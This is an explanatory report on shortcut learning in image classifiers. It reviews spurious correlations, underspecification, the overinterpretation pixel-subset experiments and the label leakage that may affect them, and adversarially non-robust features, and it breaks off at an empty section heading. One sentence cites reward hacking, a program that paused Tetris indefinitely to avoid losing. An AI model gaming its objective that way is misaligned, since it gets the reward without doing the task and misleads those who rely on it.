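# Shortcut learning in computer vision: can spurious but statistically valid features be fixed in the data, or must the network change?

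## What a shortcut is and how it can be statistically valid

In computer vision, shortcut learning is a failure in which an image classifier gives right answers for a reason its makers did not intend. A classifier is a program that assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". If most of the cows in its training photographs stood in meadows, it may learn to answer "cow" wherever there is grass. This works well on ordinary pictures of cows, so the fault stays hidden until the classifier is tested on a picture of a cow somewhere unusual, such as a beach.

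*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example that most later papers repeat. Recognition software correctly identified cows in alpine pastures. For one photograph of a cow by the sea, its most confident labels were "no person", "water" and "beach". For another, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". The opposite mistake also occurs, as when a network labels a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

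Shortcut learning is a hard problem because the correlation behind a shortcut can be real. Cows do tend to appear with grass in the photographs people take, so collecting more photographs of the same kind will not reveal that a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows.

### How a classifier learns and how researchers test it

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers collect a training set of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a cow, for example. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, has long been the standard source of labelled images.

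The network outputs a probability for each label, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty. The loss function is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 1.14 when it is 32%. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. "Standard training" below means minimising average cross-entropy on the training set in this way.

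A network with enough weights can memorise its training images. To check for this, developers set aside a random part of the collection, the test set, and measure accuracy only there. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same source in the same proportions. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so this is known as an i.i.d. test. A rule that does well on the training images but badly on the i.i.d. test has overfitted, meaning it has picked up accidents of those training images. A cue that still predicts the label on the test images is statistically valid, so it is neither noise nor a result of overfitting.

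An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, such as cows photographed away from grass. A shortcut is a decision rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. test. The intended feature, which some papers call the stable feature, is the property the makers want the classifier to use, here the animal's shape.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sorted the rules a classifier might learn into four nested sets: all possible rules, rules that solve the training set, rules that also solve the i.i.d. test, and the intended solution. They illustrated this with a toy task of telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, every star was at the top right or bottom left, every moon was at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were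 smaller than the stars.

"Answer star if any pixel is white" is a possible rule, but it fails even on the training set because both shapes contain white pixels. A rule that memorised each training drawing would solve the training set but fail on new drawings. Three different rules solve both the training set and the i.i.d. test, which are to go by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. Only shape is the intended solution, because it still works when the object moves or changes size.

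Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, one in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, on these drawings. It classified new drawings with the same layout easily. When location no longer gave the answer away, its accuracy fell to random guessing, so it had learned location and apparently nothing about shape. There is a plausible mechanical reason. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, and it can settle the matter by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two. Recognising a star wherever it appears takes far more machinery. (Geirhos and colleagues write in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not take this shortcut by design, though elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make location harder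 to use.)

No i.i.d. test could have revealed this. Shape, pixel count and location give the same answer on every drawing from the original source, so all three rules would get the same score on a test set of any size. Separating them requires images on which they disagree, which the original source never produces. Randomising the size of the objects, for instance, would rule out pixel counting. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the same authors, concludes that nothing in the training setup gives a reason to expect shape over location. That expectation comes from the people looking at the drawings.

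The same ambiguity affects full-sized systems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors with equally good i.i.d. scores. They retrained models for ordinary photographs, medical images, text and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The retrained models had the same i.i.d. accuracy but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour under specific changes to the input. If the data had made one particular flaw unavoidable, all the models should have failed in the same way.

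Geirhos and colleagues classify reward hacking as a related failure, in which a program gets its reward without doing the task. For example, one program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

### "Valid" describes the data, "spurious" the task

Counting images can show whether grass predicts the label "cow" in a given collection, but whether grass is a spurious cue depends on what the label is for. Someone building a program to guess where a photograph was taken would want it to use the grass, even though the correlation in the images would be the same.

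Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers usually do, to describe a correlation in which neither variable causes the other. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night are spuriously correlated in this sense because both follow the phase of the moon, but the relationship is stable, so either can be used to predict the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and finds that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), because it was irrelevant to the task (104), because it could do social harm (80), or because a person would not use it (53), and some gave more than one reason.

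Whether a feature counts as a shortcut can depend on the dataset's list of labels. In ImageNet, a photograph in the category "tench", a kind of fish, shows an angler holding up his catch. ImageNet has no category for anglers, so the man counts as background, and using him to predict "tench" counts as a shortcut. With a different list of labels, he could have been the subject of the picture.

Choosing an o.o.d. test also requires judgement. No rule works under every possible change of conditions, and a researcher who tests on photographs from another city may accept a cue that fails on photographs from another continent. In the rest of this report, a "spurious" feature is therefore one that is predictive in the dataset but is not part of what the label is meant to name. This definition always depends on somebody having decided what the label names.

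### A calculation with cows and grass

An invented example shows what validity implies for training. In it, cows and non-cows are equally common, and grass appears behind 95% of cows and 5% of non-cows. A shape detector is right 90% of the time for both groups, and within each group its errors are independent of the background. The expected counts in 2,000 images are as follows.

| Shape detector | Background | Cows | Non-cows | Share that are cows |
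|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Cow | No grass | 45 | 95 | 32.1% |
| Not a cow | Grass | 95 | 45 | 67.9% |
| Not a cow | No grass | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

Of the 140 images with a cow shape and no grass, 45 are cows and 95 are not, so the probability of "cow" is about 32%. A predictor that maximizes accuracy must therefore answer "not a cow" for these images, despite the evidence of the shape. It must answer "cow" for images with grass and no cow shape. In every row, the best answer is the one the background gives.

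The same result follows from multiplying odds. Write *s* for the reliability of the shape detector and *g* for that of the grass. For a cow shape without grass,

odds of "cow" = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*)/*g* = 9 × 1/19.

When the two cues conflict, the best predictor follows the more reliable one. If grass were right only 80% of the time, the odds would be 9 to 4 in favor of the shape. The absence of grass would still lower the probability of "cow" from 90% to 69%.

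Ordinary accuracy can't expose the danger of relying on grass, because grass alone scores 95% on the i.i.d. test and shape alone scores only 90%. Average cross-entropy is about 0.33 for a predictor that uses only shape, 0.20 for one that uses only grass, and 0.12 for one that combines them correctly. Standard training therefore pushes towards using both, but the combined predictor gives the same yes-or-no answers as grass alone.

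Splitting the images into four groups by label and background reveals the weakness of the predictor that follows the background. It is wrong on every image of a cow without grass, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group it handles worst) is 0%. The shape detector scores 90% in all four groups. On an o.o.d. test with the correlation reversed, so that grass appears behind 5% of cows and 95% of non-cows, the background predictor's accuracy is 5%, while the shape detector's is still 90%.

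Researchers deliberately built this situation into a coloured version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, and tinted the digits red or green so that colour predicted it better. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that a predictor that ignores colour is safe but loses information, because in any one setting colour adds to what shape reveals about the label. The paper proposes keeping such cues and relearning how to use them in each new setting, with the predictions from shape as a guide. Its proof that this can work assumes, like the cow example, that the two cues are independent given the label.

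### When the shortcut adds no information

Now suppose the shape detector is perfect and the correlation with grass is unchanged. All 50 images with a cow shape and no grass are cows. Given a cow shape, the odds of "cow" are infinite with or without grass, so grass adds no information. The best predictor on the training distribution is now also the best on beach images.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, put the contrast in terms of cows and camels. If shape predicts the animal only in part, the most accurate classifier cannot ignore the background, and its use of the background needs no further explanation. If shape predicts the animal fully, that explanation falls apart. Yet networks take shortcuts in such tasks too. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due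 to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that many perception tasks are of this sort: the colour of the hair in a portrait settles the label "blond", and the sitter's sex has nothing to add, but standard training still produces models that depend on it. The blame must then lie with the way the network learns. (Definitions in the literature do not always cover both cases; the one that Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use outside vision admits only shortcuts that add information.)

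D'Amour and colleagues make much the same distinction between structural failures, where the i.i.d. optimum requires the spurious cue, and underspecified ones, where a good rule was available but training produced a different one. Their example of a structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a classifier optimized for the best i.i.d. score should use the ink. But when the network is used in the clinic to help make the diagnosis, the ink will not be there yet.

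Correcting the shortcut lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs when grass adds information, but need not when shape settles the label. Where grass adds information, a better optimiser or a larger sample of the same photographs will only bring the network closer to a predictor that follows the grass. The remedy has to change what training rewards or what the network can use. Rebalancing the images so that grass appears behind half of the cows and half of the non-cows would make the best predictor follow the shape, at odds of 9 to 1, but its accuracy on the original mixture would be 90% instead of 95%. A network that could not see the background would also reach 90%. Where shape settles the label, a rule that ignores grass is already among the best available, and the task is to get training to find it. D'Amour and colleagues accordingly suggest that enforcing the right preferences need not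 lower i.i.d. performance.

In practice the division is a matter of degree. A photograph may contain everything needed to identify a cow, but a network trained on a limited number of images may extract the shape with only 90% reliability. For that network, the grass is still informative. If the detector is right 99.9% of the time, a cow shape detected without grass is a cow with probability 98%, and the background hardly matters. Whether shape "determines" the label therefore depends on whether we mean the shape in the image or the shape as the network extracts it.

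### Four sources of bias and three kinds of fix

When several rules fit the data equally well, factors other than the data must determine which one a learner arrives at. Together, these factors are called inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues trace to four sources.

- **Architecture.** The structure of the network makes some cues easy to compute and others hard, as the fully connected network and the stars and moons showed.
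- **Training data.** The images determine which shortcuts are on offer. Geirhos and colleagues hold that enlarging a dataset rarely removes them, because systematic biases persist in large and varied collections.
- **Loss function.** Cross-entropy gives a network little reason to go on learning once a simple predictor has brought the penalty down.
- **Optimisation.** Gradient descent tends towards simple functions, and the size of its steps matters as well: large steps favour simple patterns common to many examples, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

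Mathematical support for the role of optimisation has since grown. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose true label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which predicts it alone, while a spurious third input predicts it directly. The paper proves that this simpler cue competes with the true signal during training and eventually suppresses it when the spurious correlation is at its maximum. The result covers one small model and does not establish how strong the effect is in a network trained on photographs.

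Three kinds of remedy correspond to these sources. A dataset fix changes which images developers train on, or how they weight, edit or augment them (add altered copies, for example with the background replaced). An architectural fix changes the network's structure to make a cue unavailable or harder to use. An objective fix changes the loss function or what the model has to predict, but not the data or the network. Optimisation has no separate remedy in this scheme because nearly everyone in the field trains with some variant of gradient descent, so it does more to explain shortcuts than to distinguish remedies.

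It is not obvious in advance which of these fixes should work. Hiding the background from a network may stop it from relying on grass, but someone must first know that grass is the problem. Rebalancing cows and grass in the dataset likewise does nothing about a cue that nobody has noticed. There is also no single faulty part of the network to replace. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data and found the damage spread through all the layers, with the early ones mostly encoding the spurious cue and the late ones mostly losing the intended feature. For each shortcut, we therefore need to ask whether it adds information that the intended feature lacks, whether a change to the data, the network or the loss removes it, and how much ordinary accuracy that change loses and how much labelling work or prior knowledge of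 the cue it requires.

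## Recognising images from 5% of their pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (posted in 2020, presented at NeurIPS in 2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for shortcuts that, unlike the grass behind a cow, a person can't see and name. They masked 95% of a photograph's pixels, leaving what looks like noise to a person, and found that a network still gave the right label with high confidence. New networks trained only on such scattered pixels reached almost the same test accuracy as networks trained on whole photographs. The researchers concluded that the patterns are valid statistical regularities of the benchmarks and that removing them requires better training data. How well the results support this conclusion depends on how they chose the pixels.

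They call this failure overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation does not lower the i.i.d. test score. It also does not involve adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network), because the remaining pixels keep their original colours.

### How the search for pixels works

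A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels from which alone the network still makes its original prediction with high confidence. Let *f* be the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts for the full image *x*, and let *x*<sub>S</sub> be *x* with every pixel outside *S* replaced by the dataset's average value. Then *S* is sufficient if *f*(*x*<sub>S</sub>) ≥ τ. Carter and colleagues set τ to 0.99 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ship and deer, and to 0.9 for ImageNet.

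They find the set by backward selection:

1. Start from the whole image and note the predicted class.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, on its own, and record the probability of that class. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss does the least harm.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked. The order of removal ranks the pixels, with the last survivors at the top.
4. Starting from a blank image, restore pixels from the top of the ranking until the probability reaches τ.

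A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the search runs the network about half a million times, which took 30 to 60 seconds per image. An ImageNet image at 299 × 299 has 89,401 pixels and would need about 4 billion runs, so ImageNet required a faster version called Batched Gradient SIS. This version uses one gradient calculation to estimate how masking each pixel would change the probability. It masks the 100 pixels whose removal is estimated to keep the probability highest, then repeats the process, which takes about 900 gradient calculations in all. It then restores the pixels in batches of 100, running the network after each batch to check whether the probability meets the threshold. The resulting set is always sufficient, but it may be larger than the one the exhaustive search would have found.

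Carter and colleagues searched for sufficient subsets using three convolutional networks of different designs and sizes (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16). On the CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 25 pixels. Inception v3, a larger network trained on ImageNet, needed 9.1% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. The subsets often lay near the borders of the image or on the background, such as the plate and table around a pizza.

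The location of the pixels is weaker evidence than their number, because it depends on how the search is done. For ResNet20, the pixels clustered along the bottom border of CIFAR-10 images, but Carter and colleagues traced this to the way the algorithm broke ties. When they broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. The batched gradient version, also run on CIFAR-10, favoured the edges. They reply, correctly, that every set is sufficient wherever it lies. But if an image has several sufficient sets, finding one on the border does not show that the network ignores the object in the middle.

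### Training on the remaining pixels

A network might respond confidently to a few odd pixels because nobody trained it on masked images. To test whether the pixels carried information about the labels, Carter and colleagues ranked the pixels of every training and test image by backward selection and masked all but the top 5%. They trained new networks on the masked training images, using the true labels, and tested them on the masked test images. As a baseline, they did the same with 5% of pixels chosen at random.

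| Network | Full images | Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the remaining pixels than on the full images. A newly trained Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet images reduced to 10% of their pixels, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images.

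Four people also tried to classify the CIFAR-10 pixel subsets. Each was shown 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels, the participants' average accuracy was 19.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. It rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them, compared with roughly 94% for people shown the original photographs.

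This comparison favours the networks, because the participants got no training images and the search had selected the pixels to suit the networks. It would be fairer to compare people with networks that learned from whole photographs and had no part in the selection. Carter and colleagues tested such networks on the remnants that one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy. Like the participants, these networks misclassified most of the remnants: a second ResNet18 scored 25.8%, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%.

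Carter and colleagues take this failure to transfer as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, any of which a flexible network might learn to use. But the remaining pixels may instead be informative mainly because of the network that picked them.

### How a mask can carry the answer

Backward selection starts with the whole image and a network's prediction, and keeps the pixels that best preserve that prediction. The choice of pixels can therefore reveal what the network predicted from the removed pixels.

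Suppose that every photograph of a ship or a deer contains both blue and brown pixels, so the presence of blue does not help to distinguish them, and a network tells them apart by shape. Suppose also that when most of the picture is removed, blue pixels push the network's output towards "ship" and brown ones towards "deer". Backward selection will then keep blue pixels from the ships and brown pixels from the deer. The presence of blue now predicts the label, although the selection has not altered any of the pixels it kept. A new network trained on these pixels will learn that blue means ship, and it will score perfectly on test images that have gone through the same process.

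Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, call this label leakage. For a label *y* and selected values *x*<sub>S</sub>, a selection method is free of it if

*p*(*y* | *x*<sub>S</sub>) = *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>S</sub>, and the method selected *S*).

Knowing which method picked the pixels should not change the odds of any label. The paper's smallest example has two fair coins, each worth 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. If both coins show 1, the method reveals only the first coin. If exactly one shows 1, it reveals only the second, and if both show 0, it reveals nothing. Anyone who knows this pattern can always work out the sum, although the value of a single coin would normally leave two possible sums. The paper proves that a method avoids leaking information about the label or the hidden values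 only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it reveals. Backward selection fails this condition because its choices depend on pixels that it later masks.

Real systems have leaked labels in this way. Oosterhuis and colleagues recount how researchers trained two networks together, one to select pixels from images of handwritten digits and the other to identify the digit from those pixels. The first network learned to keep a single pixel per image, whose position indicated the digit. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe the same result, in which one black background pixel predicted the digit more than 90% of the time. They call such selections "encoding" and compare them to a method that shows a doctor the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. The doctor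 can then diagnose pneumonia from which fact is shown, although neither has anything to do with the disease.

Nobody trained backward selection to encode the class in its choice of pixels, but a mask can hold more than enough information to do so. There are roughly 2<sup>288</sup> ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, so a mask can carry up to about 288 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes fewer than 4.

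Carter and colleagues ran the search on the class the network predicted, not on the true label, so that the selection could not correct the network's mistakes. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) support this choice in *Don't be fooled* by proving that a selection based only on the image cannot, on average, make the true label more predictable than the full image does. But they also prove that a selection based on the predicted class can leak that prediction by leaving out evidence for other classes. If the network is right 95% of the time, leaking its prediction reveals almost as much as leaking the true label.

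Retraining makes the problem harder to detect, because the new network can learn whatever code the masks contain, as Jethani and colleagues warn about retrained networks in general. ROAR is a related test that removes the highest-ranked features, retrains the network and measures how far accuracy falls. Puli and colleagues (2024) prove that it can give its best possible score to an encoding selection. Their proof does not apply directly to Carter and colleagues' test, which keeps the top pixels instead of removing them.

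In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the top-ranked features and retraining, rather than removing them, to judge whether a ranking has found the features that influence a model. Removing the top features leaves behind those that counted against the predicted class, which may still outline the object. This argument supports the test as a measure of influence on the network, but it doesn't show whether the values of the retained pixels would predict the label without the network's help in choosing them.

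### What the control experiments rule out

Carter and colleagues tested every combination of selecting network and learning network, which should show whether the selected pixels leak the selecting network's answers. If they do, every network trained on those pixels should score about as well as the selecting network, whereas if the pixels only hold information about the label, a weaker network should do worse with them than a stronger one.

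| Network that selected the 5% | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| None (full images) | – | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20, the smallest of the three networks, has about 270,000 weights to ResNet18's 11 million. It scores 92.5% with full images but 94.9% with only the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18. ResNet18 drops from 95.2% to 92.5% when it is trained on the pixels selected by ResNet20. The pattern holds on corrupted test images, where ResNet20 scores 69.4% with full images and 75.1% with ResNet18's selections, the same as ResNet18 scores with full images.

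Carter and colleagues cite these cross-network results as evidence that the remnants contain no model-specific features and reflect valid signals in the dataset. The results rule out a pattern that only one architecture could learn, but not leakage, since a new network of any design could learn the selector's code. The scores move together as they would under leakage, but proving it would also require the individual predictions to match.

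Random pixels provide a cleaner test because a random mask does not depend on the image, so it cannot leak information about it. ResNet20's 50% accuracy with random pixels on CIFAR-10, five times the rate of guessing, must come from the pixels themselves. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels, only 7 points less than with the selected ones. Very sparse images are therefore informative. But random pixels fall on the object as well as the background, so these results do not show that the networks rely on spurious features.

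Another ImageNet result fits the leakage account. Inception v3's top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among its five highest-ranked, is 85.4% with random pixels and 83.7% with selected ones, even though its top-one accuracy is higher with selected pixels. A search for pixels that preserve one label would be expected to discard evidence for the next most likely labels, as Jethani and colleagues describe. ResNet50, another convolutional network, does not show this reversal, but its advantage with selected pixels shrinks from 10 percentage points in top-one accuracy to about 1 point in top-five accuracy.

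The low scores of 26% to 29% on pixels retained for another network are harder to interpret. Part of the failure must come from unfamiliarity with masked images, because these networks had trained on whole photographs and score no better than chance on random 5% subsets. The retained pixels may also hold little evidence that other networks can use.

A more direct check would be to train a network on randomly masked images and then test it on the selected pixels. The network would learn to handle missing pixels without learning the selector's patterns. Jethani and colleagues use this procedure to evaluate explanations, but Carter and colleagues do not report it. However, Puli and colleagues prove that when selections are limited to a few features, a score based on this check can still rank a selection that encodes the label in its choice of features above one that does not.

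### A sufficient subset for the wrong label

The leakage papers are about methods for explaining predictions, so applying their argument to Carter and colleagues' masks is an inference. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, criticise sufficient input subsets directly. They tested a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Using the gradient search on four random ImageNet photographs, they looked for pixels that would make the network give each of five random labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "black widow". They found a subset for every combination of photograph and label, all with confidence above 90%.

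A photograph with no gibbon in it can thus contain a small subset of pixels that is sufficient for the network to classify it as "gibbon". Chefer and colleagues conclude that a sufficient subset need not be what the network used for its original decision, and they liken the search to an adversarial attack. Their demonstration covers only 20 combinations and one kind of network, and Carter and colleagues searched only for pixels sufficient for the predicted class, not for an arbitrary one. Still, the demonstration weakens the inference that a network relies on certain pixels because they are sufficient for its prediction.

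Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient subsets of ordinary CIFAR-10 images were consistently smaller when the networks classified the image wrongly than when they classified it correctly. The opposite would be expected, because the networks were less confident on the images they got wrong, and those images should therefore need more pixels to stay above the confidence threshold. Small subsets may therefore be a warning sign of error, whether or not their exact pixels explain the decision.

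The experiments show, without any retraining, that networks give confident answers to fragments that people cannot recognise. The paper's further claim, that these fragments are regularities of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, is less well supported because it relies on the retraining scores, which leakage could have raised by an unknown amount.

### Ensembles and missing pixels

Carter and colleagues tested two partial remedies. One changes the network by using an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five ResNet18 networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The other, input dropout, is mainly a dataset fix that sets a random 20% of each image's pixels to zero during both training and testing. They measured accuracy on the ordinary test set, on CIFAR-10-C (test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions) and on CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 new photographs that other researchers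 gathered in much the same way as the originals).

| Remedy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five ResNet18s | 95.2% → 96.1% | 75.1% → 77.0% | 88.9% → 90.3% |
| Input dropout, ResNet20 | 92.5% → 91.0% | 69.4% → 75.5% | 84.0% → 81.9% |
| Input dropout, ResNet18 | 95.2% → 94.2% | 75.1% → 80.4% | 88.9% → 86.3% |
| Input dropout, VGG16 | 93.7% → 91.1% | 74.1% → 80.4% | 86.2% → 81.0% |

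Input dropout lowers ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points and accuracy on the new photographs by 2 to 5 points, but raises accuracy on corrupted images by 5 to 6 points. One possible explanation is that training with missing pixels mainly prepares a network for damaged images and does less to direct it towards the intended features. The ensemble improves all three scores, with smaller gains on the corrupted images, but it requires training and running five networks.

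Both remedies also made the sufficient subsets larger, which Carter and colleagues count as less overinterpretation because people do better when they can see more pixels. The ensemble's increase has a simpler explanation. Its members respond to different pixels, so a subset has to include evidence for several of them to make their average prediction confident. The subset would therefore grow even if all five members relied on meaningless pixels.

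### Blaming the data or the architecture

The paper supports more than one fix. After reporting that pixel subsets do not transfer between networks, Carter and colleagues write that getting networks to make predictions for the right reasons may require "clever regularization strategies and architecture design". Regularization means any addition to training that discourages some of the solutions that would fit the data. Quoted alone, their remark could suggest that they want new architectures instead of better data.

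The rest of the paper, however, leans towards fixing the data. Its list of contributions states that training data "must be carefully curated" to eliminate the artifacts. The paper describes ensembling and input dropout as no substitute for better data, and its closing discussion warns that the problem may be "difficult to overcome with ML methods alone". It calls for research both on methods that use only meaningful inputs and on ways of building datasets without spurious signals. A checklist at the end of the supplement acknowledges that such datasets could be more complex and costly to produce.

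Carter was blunter in MIT EECS's press release, *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, calling overinterpretation "a dataset problem". The release, which MIT News also published in December 2021, suggests collecting images in more controlled environments, for example by photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds.

Carter and colleagues did not test whether a curated dataset would make the subsets disappear, nor did they design an architecture to prevent them. They did try other kinds of network, but one trained to resist adversarial examples still overinterpreted CIFAR-10 images, and a vision transformer produced similarly sparse subsets on ImageNet. Plain backgrounds would presumably stop a network from using the sky to recognise traffic lights. It is less clear that they would stop a search from finding a few pixels that produce a confident answer, since Chefer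 and colleagues found such pixels even for labels unrelated to the photograph.

Another option is to change the training objective. Carter and colleagues mention methods that penalise a network for relying on the wrong pixels, but object that a person has to mark the right ones. Chefer and colleagues reduced that work. They estimated how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, then briefly retrained vision transformers with a loss that favours contributions from the object over those from the background. They needed only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, and object outlines drawn by an automatic method worked about as well as human ones. With human outlines, one standard model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.3% on ImageNet and rose from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints of objects.

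## Signals people cannot see: adversarial features and camera traces

Carter and colleagues' retraining scores are hard to interpret because their test images were masked in the same way as the training images. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had tested a similar claim, that photographs contain predictive patterns people cannot see. They avoided this problem by altering only the training images and testing on unaltered photographs. Networks trained on images whose labels looked wrong to a person still classified 44% to 88% of the test photographs correctly.

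Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool a network. Researchers had mostly treated these errors as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations often work by changing a feature that does predict the label in ordinary photographs.

### Useful features and robust features

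For a task with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

*E*[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where *E* is the average over images and their labels. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

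*E*[inf<sub>δ ∈ Δ(*x*)</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is a change to the pixels, and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes an attacker may make, usually all those below a small size ε. The "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in untouched images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation with a permitted change.

A feature that is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights *w*, can be both predictive and fragile. The most damaging change of length ε lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) by ε‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the feature's robust usefulness is ρ − ε‖*w*‖. Suppose the feature measures where an image lies along one direction in pixel space, and photographs have a standard deviation of σ in that direction. Scaling the feature to a variance of 1 makes ‖*w*‖ equal to 1/σ. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, a direction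 with σ = 10 has a robust usefulness of 0.45, but one with σ = 0.5 has a robust usefulness of −0.5. The two directions predict the label equally well in unaltered photographs, but photographs vary so little along the second that a small change can reverse its correlation with the label.

Standard training selects features only by how well they correlate with the label (ρ), so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" just as well.

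### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain non-robust features by building a training set in which only those features predicted the label.

1. They trained a network in the standard way.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a particular other class.
3. They altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to the target class.
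4. They relabelled the altered image with the target class, trained a new network on the relabelled images alone, and tested it on the original test set.

The new training set looks mislabeled to a person. For example, a clear picture of a dog may be labeled "cat". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and of a reduced ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
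|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the lowest scores but the strongest evidence. It assigns the same wrong label to every picture that looks like a dog, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by shape would mislabel every dog in the test. To score 43.7%, the network must often have followed the invisible pattern, even though the visible shape also predicted the training labels.

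Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that contained mostly the features a robust network uses. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each image instead of on the image itself. For each training photograph, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the robust network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. A new network given standard training on these images was accurate on ordinary test images and also resisted attacks fairly well. Changing the data alone can therefore remove much of the vulnerability, although making that data required a network trained with a different objective.

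### The 2019 replies

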